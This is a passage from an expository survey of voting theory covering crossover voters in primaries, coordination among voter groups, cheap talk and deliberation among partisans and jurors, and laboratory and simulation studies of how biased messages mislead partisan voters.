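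Suppose 20% of the primary electorate is loyal to Moss and 5% to Hale, regardless of the candidates' quality. Another 40% are members who want the better nominee (the matchers), and 35% are crossover voters who want the weaker one (the nonmatchers). Half of the matchers and half of the nonmatchers know who is better, and the other half of each group think it is probably Moss.

Moss is the informed-majority winner in either case. If Moss is better, Moss's loyalists and the members make up 60%. If Hale is better, Moss's loyalists and the crossover voters make up 55%.

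Informed people vote for the nominee they want, so the result depends on the uninformed, who again base their votes on what a near-tie would imply. In a large electorate, a near-tie is far more likely in the situation with the smaller expected margin, because the probability of a near-tie falls exponentially as voters are added, and falls faster when the expected margin is wider.

Suppose all the uninformed members vote for Hale and all the uninformed crossover voters vote for Moss. Moss then leads by 10 points if Hale is better and by 15 if Moss is better. A tie among 1,000 other voters is about 570 times as likely if Hale is better as if Moss is, so an uninformed voter who imagines casting the deciding vote should conclude that Hale is better, despite having expected Moss to be. Members should therefore vote for Hale and crossover voters for Moss, as they already do. Moss, the informed-majority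 winner, wins either way.

The same electorate has another equilibrium in which it fails:

| How the uninformed vote | Hale–Moss if Hale is better | Hale–Moss if Moss is better |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is uninformed | 45–55 | 40–60 |
| Members for Hale, crossover voters for Moss | 45–55 | 42.5–57.5 |
| Crossover voters for Hale, 2.5 points of members for Moss, other members abstain | 42.5–40 | 40–42.5 |

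In the last row, the margin is 2.5 points whoever is better, so a near-tie is very weak evidence about the candidates. In equilibrium, it leaves Moss only slightly more likely to be better, but that is enough for uninformed crossover voters to choose Hale. Informed members outnumber informed crossover voters, so informed votes favour the better candidate on balance. Most uninformed members therefore abstain because of the swing voter's curse. The same balance of informed votes gives crossover voters a reason never to abstain, since abstaining would leave the decision to people who mostly want the opposite.

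When Hale is better, crossover voters and Moss's loyalists both want Moss, but half of the crossover voters don't know Hale is better and vote for Hale. In that case, with 10,001 voters, Hale wins about 99.7% of the time, although 55% of the electorate would rather have Moss.

Kim and Fey show that the disappointed majority can be as large as two thirds. In the worst case, loyalists for one candidate, matchers and nonmatchers are almost equal in number, the other candidate has no loyalists, and very few voters are informed. In one of their examples, 64% of voters want the candidate who loses. The winner gets only 50.07% of the vote, so the election would be close to a coin toss in a town, and the result would be reliable only with millions of voters.

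The failure can occur only if Moss's advantage in loyalists (15 points here) is at least as large as the members' advantage over crossover voters (5) and no larger than the uninformed crossover vote (17.5). If more than about 57% of members and crossover voters knew the truth, the bad equilibrium would disappear. Even when it exists, it leads to the wrong winner only when the candidate voters expected to be worse turns out to be better.

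Whether this is a failure depends on the standard. In the bad equilibrium, the better nominee wins in both situations, but the informed majority loses because it includes people who want the party to nominate badly. In disputes where "better" means only what each group gains, the majority's loss is not offset by the choice of a better option.

### A general test, and a school in an unknown place

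*Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Bhattacharya, 2007) shows that a large election elects the informed-majority winner under any voting rule exactly when the people who want a candidate in one situation include everyone who wants that candidate in the other. Partisans and unaligned voters meet this condition, since any of them who would want Hale as the worse candidate would also want Hale as the better one. Crossover voters violate it because they want Hale only as the worse candidate.

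In the published version, *Preference Monotonicity and Information Aggregation in Elections* (2013), the condition is that whenever beliefs shift in a given direction, a randomly chosen voter is more likely to switch towards a particular candidate than away from them. If preferences violate this condition, many voting rules have equilibria in which the wrong candidate wins with high probability.

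The condition can fail even when members outnumber crossover voters. Suppose crossover voters abandon Hale once the chance that Hale is better reaches 30%, while members support Hale only once it reaches 60%. As that chance rises from 20% to 50%, Hale loses the crossover voters without gaining any members' votes.

*Condorcet Jury Theorem in a Spatial Model of Elections* (Bhattacharya 2021) places voters and policies on a line from left to right, with voters unsure exactly where the policies lie. When voters know which policy is further left, large elections choose the one that most voters would prefer if they knew both positions. When a proposal might lie on either side of the alternative, there are three kinds of equilibrium, and only one of them guarantees this result.

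A similar conflict arises when a city votes on a tax to build a school before anyone knows which district will get it. Say 55% of voters live in the east, 35% live in the west, and 10% oppose the tax wherever the school goes. If voters knew the school was going to the east, a majority would approve the tax.

The tax can fail anyway if the two districts vote as blocs. Suppose everyone in the east votes against it, and almost everyone in the west votes for it. The few western voters who respond to evidence are more likely to vote yes when the school is going to the west, so a near-tie is very unlikely either way but much more likely in that case. Voters who base their choice on what a near-tie would imply conclude that the west will get the school, so they keep voting the same way. In the other bad equilibrium, only those with the most to gain vote for the tax, and only if their signals point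 to their own district. Bhattacharya shows that both equilibria exist even when private signals are very accurate.

Bhattacharya suggests that this could explain why referendums favour the status quo. Australian voters have approved only 8 of 44 proposed constitutional amendments, and about 41% of statewide ballot initiatives in the United States passed between 1904 and 2019. These figures are weak evidence, because voters who understood the proposals and disliked them would produce the same pattern. There is better evidence that voters are unsure about the order of the alternatives. Bhattacharya cites the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who examined six issues in American and European elections and found that, on each, fewer than half of respondents could initially place the candidates in the right order. Ordering the candidates is likely to be even harder in primaries, because both belong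 to the same party.

Voting can fail even when voters don't start out in opposing groups. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2024), in *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, describe three people voting on a policy that will give two of them a gain of 2 and the third a loss of 3. Nobody knows who will lose, so each expects to gain 1/3 on average, and all three would approve the policy. Now suppose each has a small chance of privately learning their own result, and those who learn nothing vote no. Ann, who is uninformed, can change the result only if someone else votes yes, and that person must know they will gain. The other gain is then about equally likely to go to Ann or to the third voter. Ann would therefore lose 0.5 on average if her vote decided the result, so she votes no. The policy almost always fails, although all three usually think it is worthwhile. In another equilibrium, uninformed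 voters approve it.

### If groups can coordinate

Voters in these bad equilibria are stuck because each decides alone. If all the crossover voters in the primary agreed to vote for Moss, Moss would win regardless of which candidate was better. They would get the weaker nominee whenever Hale is better, and lose nothing when Moss is better, because Moss already wins in that case.

Han and colleagues proved a theorem about this kind of group action. In their model, some voters are partisans who vote for their own side, and the rest are unaligned. An arrangement is stable if no group can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its votes together, where that amount shrinks to zero as the electorate grows. As mentioned, they proved that every stable arrangement leads a large electorate to the informed-majority winner. They also proved that every arrangement that does so is stable, and that at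 least one always exists. The definition has to allow tiny gains because in some elections three groups can take turns making small improvements forever.

The proof compares what each group could gain by changing how it votes. If the informed-majority winner almost always wins, unaligned voters already have nearly everything they want. The two parties' supporters can't gain together, because one side's gain is the other's loss, and neither side can gain alone, because its members already vote for their own candidate. If the informed-majority winner often loses, the unaligned voters can all gain by switching to a way of voting that almost always elects that candidate.

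In the lopsided town, unaligned voters reach such an arrangement by sometimes voting against a signal for Brandt, but only if they know the party shares. If they wrongly believed the parties were equal in size, they would follow their signals and elect Brandt even when Hale is better. Han and colleagues assume the shares are common knowledge, which excludes the kind of uncertainty that Feddersen and Pesendorfer found damaging. They also assume that every voter likes a given option more in one situation than in the other, which excludes crossover voters.

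*Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) drops that last assumption. In its model, all voters respond to the truth, but a minority wants the opposite of what the majority wants, and any group can coordinate. In the primary with 800 members and 200 crossover voters, members who follow their signals split 440–360 for Hale when Hale is better. If the crossover voters all vote for Moss, Moss wins 560–440. Members can lean towards Hale to prevent this, but then crossover voters can switch to Hale and get Hale elected when Moss is better.

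The majority is safe only if its own votes give the right candidate more than half of the total, whichever candidate that is. If signals are right with probability p in either case, the majority's share of voters must exceed 1/(2p). This is the fixed-partisan condition again, with the whole minority treated as one loyal bloc. At p = 0.55, the majority must make up at least 91% of the electorate. Below that share no arrangement is stable, so the theory doesn't predict who wins.

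A different voting rule would help only a little. Deng and colleagues designed one that asks voters which group they belong to and what their signals are, and chooses what the larger group wants. In one of their examples, their rule lowers the required majority from 83% to 80%. When signals are equally accurate in both situations, it makes no difference. They proved that, under mild assumptions, no rule that treats all voters alike can do better.

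These conditions are demanding because they allow every crossover voter to join a single coalition. *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations* (Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2025) limits the size of the coalitions. Suppose all the crossover voters in the same primary vote for Hale. Members with a signal for Moss vote for Moss, and those with a signal for Hale vote for Hale slightly less than 83% of the time. Hale then gets almost 567 votes when better and just under 500 when worse. Crossover voters can overturn the result only when Hale is better, and about 67 of the 200 would have to switch to Moss together. In a large electorate with these proportions, the arrangement is stable as long as no more than about a third of the crossover voters can coordinate.

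If signals are equally accurate in both situations, a good arrangement can still withstand coalitions of up to (2p − 1)/4 of the electorate as the majority's share approaches one half.

| Signals are right | Majority needed if any group can coordinate | Largest coalition that a bare majority can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 91% | 2.5% of the electorate |
| 75% of the time | 67% | 12.5% |
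| 90% of the time | 56% | 20% |

The 2025 result guarantees less than the 2023 theorem. It shows that a good arrangement exists and that small groups can't upset it, but it doesn't show that every stable arrangement is good or that voters would find the good one. An organised party could easily exceed the 2.5% limit in the first row.

### Voters who care about both ideology and quality

A conflict can also keep a large electorate from choosing the better candidate when everyone leans the same way. Odora (2024), in *Fragility of The Condorcet Jury Theorem*, a working paper from Waseda University, studies voters who support the better candidate when the quality gap is large and their own side when it is small. Each voter is equally likely to belong to either side.

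Let θ measure the candidates' relative quality, from 0 (Brandt is far better) to 1 (Hale is far better), with every value equally likely. A voter's signal favours Hale with probability θ. Suppose Hale's supporters prefer Hale whenever θ is above 0.3, and Brandt's supporters do so only when it is above 0.7. The two sides then disagree whenever θ is between 0.3 and 0.7, which happens in 40% of elections.

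If everyone followed their signals, a near-tie would mean that the signals were almost evenly split, so θ would be close to 0.5. The two sides disagree at that value, so each voter should support their own side. If everyone does so, voters learn nothing about quality from a near-tie and have only their own signals to go on. A single signal for Hale raises the best estimate of θ from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 0.7, so Brandt's supporters stay with Brandt. Everyone then votes for their own side, and because each voter is equally likely to be on either side, even a far better candidate wins only half the time.

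Odora proves that this happens whenever the chance of disagreement is at least one third. When the chance is smaller, voters sometimes follow a signal that goes against their side, but they do so less and less as the electorate grows. Odora leaves open whether large elections still find the better candidate in that case.

This seems to contradict Feddersen and Pesendorfer, since good news about Hale makes all of Odora's voters more favourable to Hale. The results probably differ because Feddersen and Pesendorfer allow a continuous range of preferences, so some voters are always close enough to indifference to respond to evidence. Odora has only two kinds of voter, and in the example neither is close enough to indifference for one signal to matter. Odora also considers only equilibria in which the two sides mirror each other. Real electorates contain many degrees of party loyalty, so Odora's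 conclusion is less likely to apply to them in full, though it may describe a polarised electorate with few voters in between.

### When candidates choose what to offer

Unlike the models discussed so far, the one in *Wisdom of the crowd?* (Prato and Wolton 2022) lets candidates choose their policies in response to voters. Prato and Wolton found that partisan bias among voters can then improve the result. In the model, which they first set out in a working paper (Prato and Wolton 2017), one of two policies is right, and voters and candidates all want it. The candidates also want to win. If they offer different policies, informed voters ensure that the candidate with the right one wins a large election. If they offer the same policy, the winner is random.

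Suppose neither candidate knows which policy is right, but everyone thinks the popular one has a 70% chance of being right. If one candidate offers the popular policy, the other wins 30% of the time by offering the alternative and 50% of the time by offering the same policy. Candidates who care enough about winning therefore both offer the popular policy, which is wrong 30% of the time. Adding voters doesn't help in those cases, because neither candidate offers the right policy.

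A small partisan tilt changes these incentives. Suppose voters slightly favour Brandt, so that Brandt wins whenever the two policies are the same, but informed voters still decide the election when the policies differ. Hale now loses by copying Brandt and so has a reason to offer a different policy, while Brandt has a reason to copy Hale. Both therefore have to be unpredictable. If both care only about winning, in equilibrium Hale offers the popular policy 30% of the time and Brandt offers it 70% of the time. Their policies differ in 58% of elections, and the wrong policy wins 21% of the time instead of 30%.

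## What happens when partisans talk before the vote

In the models so far, voters learn about the candidates only from their own signals and from what a near-tie would imply. Real voters also talk before election day. If everyone in a town honestly shared what they knew, they would go to the polls with nearly complete information, and the voting rule would hardly matter to unaligned voters. But a partisan who can change other people's votes may gain more from one false statement than from one distorted ballot.

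### Why listeners discount a partisan's word

Suppose an unaligned voter thinks Hale and Brandt are equally likely to be the better candidate, and asks a supporter of Brandt for an opinion. The supporter has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They praise Brandt whenever the signal favours Brandt, and sometimes when it favours Hale. What the listener should conclude depends on how often the supporter lies about a signal for Hale:

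| How often the supporter hides a signal for Hale | Chance that Brandt is better, after praise for Brandt | Chance that Hale is better, after praise for Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 70% | 70% |
| Half the time | 57% | 70% |
| Nine times in ten | 51% | 70% |
| Always | 50% | The supporter never praises Hale |

As lying becomes more common, a Brandt supporter's praise for Brandt becomes less informative, but their praise for Hale remains just as informative because they have no reason to invent it. The same pattern appeared in the votes, where a partisan's vote against their own party was the most informative in the town.

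If the supporter wants Brandt to win whatever the evidence, a listener who believed them would give them a reason to lie whenever the evidence favored Hale, so honest talk can't be an equilibrium between the two. Economists call messages like these cheap talk, because the sender faces no penalty for sending them and the listener can't check them. A supporter with a smaller stake can still make one believable statement, that Hale is better by more than the supporter's threshold, because in that case the supporter wants Hale to win too.

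### When honest talk can be an equilibrium

The theory of talk before a vote grew out of work on juries. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan 2000) models jurors who hold a non-binding straw poll, see the result and then cast their real votes. If all the jurors would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, they can safely report what they know, and the jury decides as if it had pooled all its information, whatever the voting rule. If their standards differ and everyone knows how, no voting rule guarantees full honesty.

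Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, use a jury of three to explain why. Each juror privately sees one piece of evidence, which is correct with probability p. Two jurors are cautious and want to convict only if all three pieces point to guilt. The third is strict and wants to convict if at least one does. The strict juror's report can change the verdict only when both cautious jurors have seen evidence of guilt. In that case the strict juror wants a conviction whatever their own evidence, and so does best to always report evidence of guilt.

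Honesty becomes possible when jurors don't know one another's standards. Consider a strict juror who has seen evidence of innocence, in a jury that decides by majority. A false report of guilt helps this juror if the other two are cautious and have both seen evidence of guilt. It hurts if the other two are strict and have both seen evidence of innocence, because the lie would persuade them to convict a defendant whom all three want to acquit. Let q be the chance that any other juror is cautious. Telling the truth is the better choice when

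((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

The right-hand side falls as the evidence gets more accurate, because the other two jurors are then more likely to have seen what this juror saw, and in that case a lie would mislead allies. A cautious juror who has seen evidence of guilt faces the same condition with q and 1 − q exchanged, so the jurors most tempted to lie are those who expect to be outnumbered.

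| Chance that any given juror belongs to the commoner type | Accuracy needed for everyone to be honest |
|---|---|
| 50% | Anything above 50% |
| 60% | About 74% |
| 70% | About 86% |
| 80% | About 94% |

*In Defense of Exclusionary Deliberation* (2007) shows that honest talk can be an equilibrium if and only if people of every type are optimistic that their own type is the majority. Both sides can be optimistic only while it is uncertain which side is larger, so a reliable poll that settles this could end honest discussion between them.

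A unanimity rule removes even this possibility. A juror who can block a conviction alone can safely make a false report of guilt, because they can still vote to acquit if the others' reports favour innocence. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that full honesty is possible under unanimity only if it is known that the jurors will always agree on the verdict once they share the evidence. Austen-Smith and Feddersen assume that everyone agrees which way a piece of evidence points, which makes honest talk easier than it would be among people who see what they hope to see.

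Talking before a vote may make the voting rule less important, unless the rule is unanimity. According to *Deliberative Voting*, if a group can talk in any way it likes before voting, every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. If people agree during discussion and then all vote the same way, no single vote can change the result, whether the rule requires 51% or 70%. Two groups with different rules may still settle on different outcomes from that set.

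In an election, listeners want to know a speaker's party so they can discount what the speaker says. But this work implies that speakers have less reason to be honest when everyone knows their party. Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that requiring people to declare their biases before a debate discourages them from sharing everything they know.

### Why large electorates make honesty harder

In the three-person jury, people stay honest because they fear misleading their allies. Odora (2025) proves in *Deliberation and Voting* that this fear isn't enough in a large electorate. When voters care about both ideology and quality, truthful talk is not an equilibrium under any voting rule once the electorate is large enough.

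In the earlier example, Hale's supporters prefer Hale once relative quality θ exceeds 0.3, while Brandt's supporters prefer Hale only once it exceeds 0.7. The number of voters matters because if 1,001 voters all announced their signals truthfully, everyone could estimate θ closely from the share of signals that favoured Hale.

Now consider a Hale supporter whose own signal favours Brandt. A lie can matter only when the estimate is on the edge of one of the two thresholds:

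- If the estimate is just below 0.7, a false report for Hale can persuade Brandt's supporters to vote for Hale. The liar prefers Hale by 0.4 (0.7 minus their own threshold of 0.3), so this is a substantial gain.
- If the estimate is just below 0.3, a false report can persuade other Hale supporters to stay with Hale when they would do slightly better with Brandt. One report in 1,001 moves the estimate by only about 0.001, so the loss is tiny.

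A signal for Brandt makes an estimate near 0.3 just over twice as likely as one near 0.7, but that difference hardly matters when the gain is hundreds of times the loss. In a group of three, one report moves the estimate by 0.2, so misleading one's allies could be a serious mistake.

In an earlier version, Odora (2021) concluded from this that large elections can't rely on truthful talk to find both the better candidate when there is one and the majority's favourite when there isn't. The theorem rules out everyone being completely honest, but people may still learn something from partly honest messages. In the 2024 working paper, Odora left open whether such messages would help a large electorate choose the better candidate.

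### Partisans and messages in the laboratory

Ryan (2011), in *Social Networks as a Shortcut to Correct Voting*, tested what people do when they have both a reason to share information and a reason to distort it. Ryan put 135 students into groups of nine, each with three members of party A, three of party B and three unaligned. Two computer-generated candidates, Adams and Bates, each offered a common benefit of 20 to 100 points, paid to everyone in the group if that candidate won. Partisans also gained 10 to 20 points if their party won and lost the same amount if it lost.

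Nobody knew the common benefits. Each student received between zero and four clues, each within 25 points of the truth, and estimated both candidates' benefits. Everyone then sent estimates to three other students, one from each party and one unaligned. They could send different numbers to different people, and the numbers didn't have to be true. They knew one another's party and number of clues. After a second round of messages, the group voted and received points that depended on who won.

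Talk helped unaligned students who had no clues of their own, but it did not help partisans without clues. Students with clues absorbed biased messages into their estimates, which led to more incorrect votes in some networks. A vote was correct if it went to the candidate who would pay that student more, including the party stake. Among partisans with clues, 88% of choices were correct before any messages, and 80% of votes were correct after two rounds of messages.

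A partisan should have voted for the rival only if the rival's common benefit exceeded that of their own candidate by at least twice the partisan's stake, or 20 to 40 points. With benefits drawn evenly from 20 to 100, this happens in about one election in five, so a partisan who ignored all evidence and always voted for their own party would have been right about 80% of the time. Informed partisans did no better on average after the messages, although they may have made different mistakes.

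The online appendix to *How Gender Affects the Efficacy of Discussion as an Information Shortcut* reanalyses these 80% and 88% figures by gender. Talking made almost no difference to men's accuracy, but it lowered the share of correct votes among women by thirteen percentage points. The reanalysis covers only partisans who had at least one clue, and the 45 unaligned students were too few to divide by gender.

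The new experiment in that work suggests a reason. In groups of seven, people with information advised people without it, and everyone knew how far apart their interests were. When adviser and listener would have preferred different candidates, women gave honest advice 54% of the time and men 34%. About half the men lied every time they had a reason to, compared with about a fifth of the women. As listeners, women did better than men when the adviser's interests matched theirs but worse when the interests conflicted, apparently because they trusted advice they should have ignored. People who lie less may also expect others to lie less.

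These results fall between the two simple predictions. Even with a clear motive to lie, a large minority told the truth, so listeners had some reason to consider what they heard, but many relied on it too heavily.

### Selective sharing without lies

Partisans can also mislead people by sharing only the true facts that help their side. In *News We Like to Share*, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019) studied this in laboratory elections where participants could share or withhold a piece of news but not alter it. Each participant supported one of two candidates but earned more if the correct candidate won. Some could share news with everyone, some only with their own party, and some with nobody.

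Participants shared news that favoured their own candidate more often than news that didn't. They did so even when everyone was certain to receive a piece of news, and others could therefore infer that a silent person was withholding unfavourable news. Sharing seems to have been partly expressive, like cheering, since people gave little thought to how others would use the news.

Sharing news through networks improved the groups' decisions when the sources were unbiased. In other sessions, each party received news from a source biased towards its own candidate, and sharing made decisions markedly worse.

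Listeners could have avoided this damage by allowing for the bias in their news. In the sessions with moderate bias, a party's source reported favourable news 90% of the time when its candidate was the correct one and 60% of the time when it wasn't. A favourable report was thus only 1.5 times as likely when the candidate was correct, so it deserved little weight. An unfavourable report was four times as likely when the candidate was wrong, which made it stronger evidence than any report from an unbiased source, where the ratio was 2.3. But most listeners took reports at face value, even in sessions where the news had no connection with the truth. Pogorelskiy and Shum conclude that poor news did more harm than confining people to their own party's network.

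### Simulating an election with partisan messages

Laboratory groups are small, and their members exchange only a few messages. Lee and Hsiao (2025), in *When Networks Mislead*, used a computer simulation to follow 1,000 voters through 500 rounds of talk. Their rules resemble Ryan's experiment:

1. Each candidate has a quality between 20 and 80. A third of voters support each party and a third are unaligned. Each partisan has a stake b between 1 and 10 and gains b if their party wins or loses b if it doesn't.
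2. Each voter receives one to four very noisy signals about each candidate, with a standard deviation of 40 points, and averages them.
3. In every round, each voter sends an estimate of both candidates to everyone they are connected to, about six people on average. Unaligned voters report what they believe. Partisans add b to their own candidate's score and subtract b from the rival's.
4. Listeners move their estimates some of the way towards the messages they receive. Partisans give a weight of 1 to messages from allies, 0.5 to messages from unaligned voters and 0 to messages from the other party. Unaligned voters listen only to one another.
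5. After the last round, everybody votes for the candidate who seems better for them, with their party stake included.

Lee and Hsiao count a vote as correct if the voter would have cast it with full knowledge. In one typical run, the stronger candidate's true quality was 77.9 and the weaker candidate's was 46.4. Talking helped everyone at first because it averaged out the noise. Unaligned voters kept improving, from about 80% correct to nearly 90%. Supporters of the weaker candidate began to get worse after about 20 rounds and ended at about 20% correct. By then they rated their own candidate at about 90 and the rival at about 40.

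Across 2,000 simulations, accuracy was about 0.60 when the candidates were nearly equal in quality, fell to about 0.50 when the gap was 20 to 30 points, then rose to about 0.80 at the largest gaps. In other simulations, raising the unaligned share of the electorate from one sixth to one half raised average accuracy from 0.55 to 0.75.

### How far repeated exaggeration can go

The rules allow a simple calculation of where a partisan's beliefs settle. Take a partisan with m allied neighbours and m unaligned ones. Suppose the allies all have the same stake b and the same estimate x of their own candidate, and the unaligned neighbours have learned the true quality θ. The partisan hears x + b from each ally and θ from each unaligned neighbour. Their estimate stops moving when it equals the weighted average of these messages:

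x = (m(x + b) + 0.5mθ) / 1.5m, which gives x = θ + 2b

The partisan overrates their own candidate by 2b and underrates the rival by the same amount. The exaggeration is larger than b because allies add b to estimates that are already inflated and pass them on. It stops growing when the partisan's belief is far enough from the unaligned neighbours' reports that the pull of those reports offsets the bias.

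If the rival is really better by g, the misled partisan sees a gap of only g − 4b. They cross over only if the gap they see is more than 2b, so they stay loyal until g exceeds 6b. With full knowledge, they would have crossed over once g exceeded 2b. Supporters of the weaker candidate therefore wrongly stay loyal when the gap is between 2b and 6b.

With the average stake of 5.5, that range is 11 to 33 points, which matches the simulation's dip at gaps of 20 to 30. Smaller gaps do less harm because party loyalty is then the right choice for most partisans, and larger gaps are too big for the exaggeration to hide.

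If a partisan has m allied and u unaligned neighbours, the same steps give a distortion of 2b × m/u for each candidate:

| Allies for each unaligned neighbour | Each candidate misjudged by (b = 5.5) | Quality gaps at which a supporter of the weaker candidate is wrongly loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 points | 11 to 22 |
| 1 | 11 points | 11 to 33 |
| 2 | 22 points | 11 to 55 |
| 4 | 44 points | Every gap above 11 |

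In the typical run, supporters of the weaker candidate overrated their own side by about 44 points and underrated the other by about 38. The calculation gives 11 points for an even mix of neighbours. Distortions around four times that size correspond to three or four allies for each unaligned neighbour.

Part of the difference probably comes from the shape of the network. A partisan's allies each have at least one ally, the partisan, so their circles are more one-sided than the town as a whole. Suppose an ally has three contacts, including the partisan, and each of the other two is equally likely to belong to either party or to neither. There is a 44% chance that both are partisans. An ally in that position hears nothing from outside their party, and their belief settles b above the average of their allies' beliefs, however inflated that average is. The calculation leaves out these isolated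 voters, so it shows why there is a range of wrong loyalty but gives its limits only roughly.

### Testing the simulation's claims

In Lee and Hsiao's model, beliefs can be distorted by more than the bias b that partisans add, because partisans add b again every time they pass an estimate on. Lee and Hsiao instead explain the distortion by saying that the total bias grows with the number of partisans. The sum does grow, but voters in the model average the messages they hear, and the average of a hundred messages that are each 5 points too high is also 5 points too high. In the steady state, the distortion depends on the ratio of allies to unaligned neighbours, so someone with ten of each is misled exactly as much as someone with two of each.

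The highest reported accuracy, about 0.80, is for gaps "above 60 units", but the model draws both qualities from the range 20 to 80, so no gap can exceed 60. Only about 3% of elections drawn this way, or about 56 of the 2,000 simulations, would have a gap above 50, so there is less evidence for the right-hand side of the U than for the rest.

The low point of 0.50 is also hard to reproduce. With three equal groups, overall accuracy is 63% if all supporters of the stronger candidate vote correctly, all supporters of the weaker one vote wrongly and 90% of unaligned voters are right. Elsewhere in the paper, baseline accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.95. The steady-state calculation supports the claim that moderate gaps are the most dangerous, but the exact accuracy figures deserve less trust.

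Under the same simple assumptions, overall accuracy is 57% if unaligned voters make up a sixth of the electorate and 70% if they make up half. Replacing partisans, who often choose wrongly, with unaligned voters, who usually choose correctly, therefore accounts for about 13 of the 20 points that Lee and Hsiao report. The rest must come from partisans becoming less misled. The formula predicts this, because the change reduces the number of allies per unaligned neighbour from 2.5 to 0.5, which reduces the distortion from 5b to b.

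Lee and Hsiao also claim that a few extreme partisans can mislead a whole party. To test this, they draw stakes from a distribution with a parameter β and find that supporters of the weaker candidate do much worse once β falls below 0.3. But lowering β raises the average stake as well as the number of extreme stakes. The average is 1/β, so it rises from 2.5 at β = 0.4 to 10 at β = 0.1. A general increase in partisanship could therefore produce the same result.

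None of this shows that the wrong candidate would win. With three equal groups, the weaker candidate gets at most the loyal third and a tenth of the unaligned third, or about 37% of the vote. Exaggeration could change the winner only if the weaker candidate's party outnumbered the other by about 27 points, because the unaligned third gives the better candidate a lead of that size when 90% of them are right. Talk among partisans affects the result more in a town where the parties are unequal, because it can keep a large party loyal to a candidate its own members would reject if they knew the truth.

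The least realistic assumption is that nobody adapts. Lee and Hsiao acknowledge that their partisans always exaggerate by the same amount and their listeners never change whom they trust. A listener who knew that allies add 5.5 points on average could subtract 5.5 from each message, and the distortion would disappear on average. Speakers might respond by exaggerating more, so the outcome would depend on how both sides adjust. When Lee and Hsiao removed unaligned voters, some partisans came to rate their candidate at nearly 500 on a scale that ends at 80. Real listeners would surely have stopped believing their allies long before that. But participants in Pogorelskiy and Shum's experiment took biased reports at face value, so it is plausible that listeners discount too little.

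Accuracy was between 0.80 and 1.0 when unaligned voters had the most connections, and between 0.60 and 0.80 when partisans did. This follows from the rule that partisans half-trust unaligned voters. When Lee and Hsiao made partisans ignore unaligned voters, the unaligned voters stayed accurate, but partisans' beliefs moved away from the truth almost as much as they would have with no unaligned voters. Unaligned voters' estimates also drifted when they gave partisans even a little weight.

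### Like-minded groups with nothing to win

In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola found that partisans' estimates became more accurate when they exchanged them only with members of their own party, and that the two parties' beliefs moved closer together. Participants estimated politically charged facts, such as the number of unauthorised immigrants in the United States. According to *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), each party had 16 groups, of which 12 communicated through a network and four served as a comparison.

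Averaging alone can't explain this, because a bias that everyone shares remains in the average. Whether discussion improves the average depends on who changes their mind more. Suppose the true value is 10, one person guesses 10 and another guesses 20, so their average is 15. If the accurate person moves a fifth of the way towards the other and the inaccurate one moves three fifths of the way, they end at 12 and 14, and the average improves to 13. If the inaccurate person moves a fifth of the way and the accurate one moves three fifths, they end at 18 and 16, and the average worsens to 17.

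Theories of polarisation predict that talking will make partisan groups less accurate, since the most partisan people should be the least willing to listen. Becker and his colleagues built that assumption into a simulation and compared the results with the experiment, where talking improved accuracy even within a single party.

The experiment and Lee and Hsiao's model differ mainly in what people gain by talking. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker says that the participants were motivated to be accurate and that more research is needed on groups that would rather stir up controversy. Nobody in the experiment could win an election by persuading the others. When b is zero in Lee and Hsiao's model, partisans also add no bias to their messages, and talking only averages out their noise. The two results are compatible, and they suggest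 that hearing only from one's own party does much less damage than hearing from people who want to influence one's vote.

The experiment does not show how the same partisans would talk during a campaign. It also tested factual estimates, such as the number of immigrants, which people can compare on a common scale. Opinions about a candidate's competence have no such scale, so listeners have a harder time noticing when an ally's view is extreme.

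### When honest dissent misleads the majority

Talk can lead a group to the wrong candidate even if nobody has a party stake and nobody lies. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models discussions in which people share evidence only when they disagree with the current majority, because they believe the group is about to make a mistake. They disclose every fact that supports their view, while those who agree with the majority see no need to speak.

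Suppose there are 100 relevant facts about the mayoral candidates, of which 60 favour Hale and 40 favour Brandt, so Hale is better. Each voter starts with 25 facts picked at random and supports the candidate whom most of those 25 favour. Nearly nine voters in ten support Hale at first.

The minority who favour Brandt then disclose what they know. In a large town they hold all 40 facts for Brandt between them, so everyone learns all 40. No voter has more than 25 facts for Hale, so all of Hale's supporters switch to Brandt. Nobody disagrees any more, so the discussion stops and most of the facts for Hale never come out.

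The outcome depends on how much people knew beforehand:

| Facts each voter knows at the start | Majority before talk | After Brandt's supporters speak | Final result in a very large town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Hale | Everyone for Brandt | Brandt |
| 55 | Hale | Brandt, with a few still for Hale | Hale |
| 75 | Hale | Hale | Hale |

In the middle row, about one voter in a thousand knows enough facts favoring Hale to remain unconvinced. These voters are now the dissenters, and in a large enough town they collectively know all 60 facts favoring Hale. Once they share those facts, everyone returns to Hale. A town of 1,001 might have only one such voter, or none.

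Bauer and Haret prove that discussion leads a large group to choose the worse candidate whenever each person starts with no more facts than the total number favouring that candidate, which is 40 here. They acknowledge that this may be the more realistic case, since few people gather 40 facts before forming an opinion. In simulations, the better candidate usually won when evidence for them was somewhat harder to find, because their supporters started out as the minority, spoke up and won the others over.

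Bauer and Haret leave out strategic behaviour, so they don't say what partisans would do. Under their rules, partisans on both sides could help by publishing every fact that favoured their side, whether or not it was ahead. All 100 facts would then be in the open, and anyone who counted them would choose Hale. This works only if both parties are equally thorough, listeners give each fact the same weight whoever reports it, and the facts can be checked, unlike a partisan's bare opinion of a candidate.

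## Combining scores when some judges exaggerate

A town can ask its voters to grade the candidates instead of choosing between them. A score from 0 to 100 carries more information than a single vote, but it also gives partisans more room to exaggerate. How much exaggerating helps them depends on how the town combines each candidate's scores, usually by taking the mean or the median (the middle score when the scores are sorted).

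### Galton's ox and the case for the middle score

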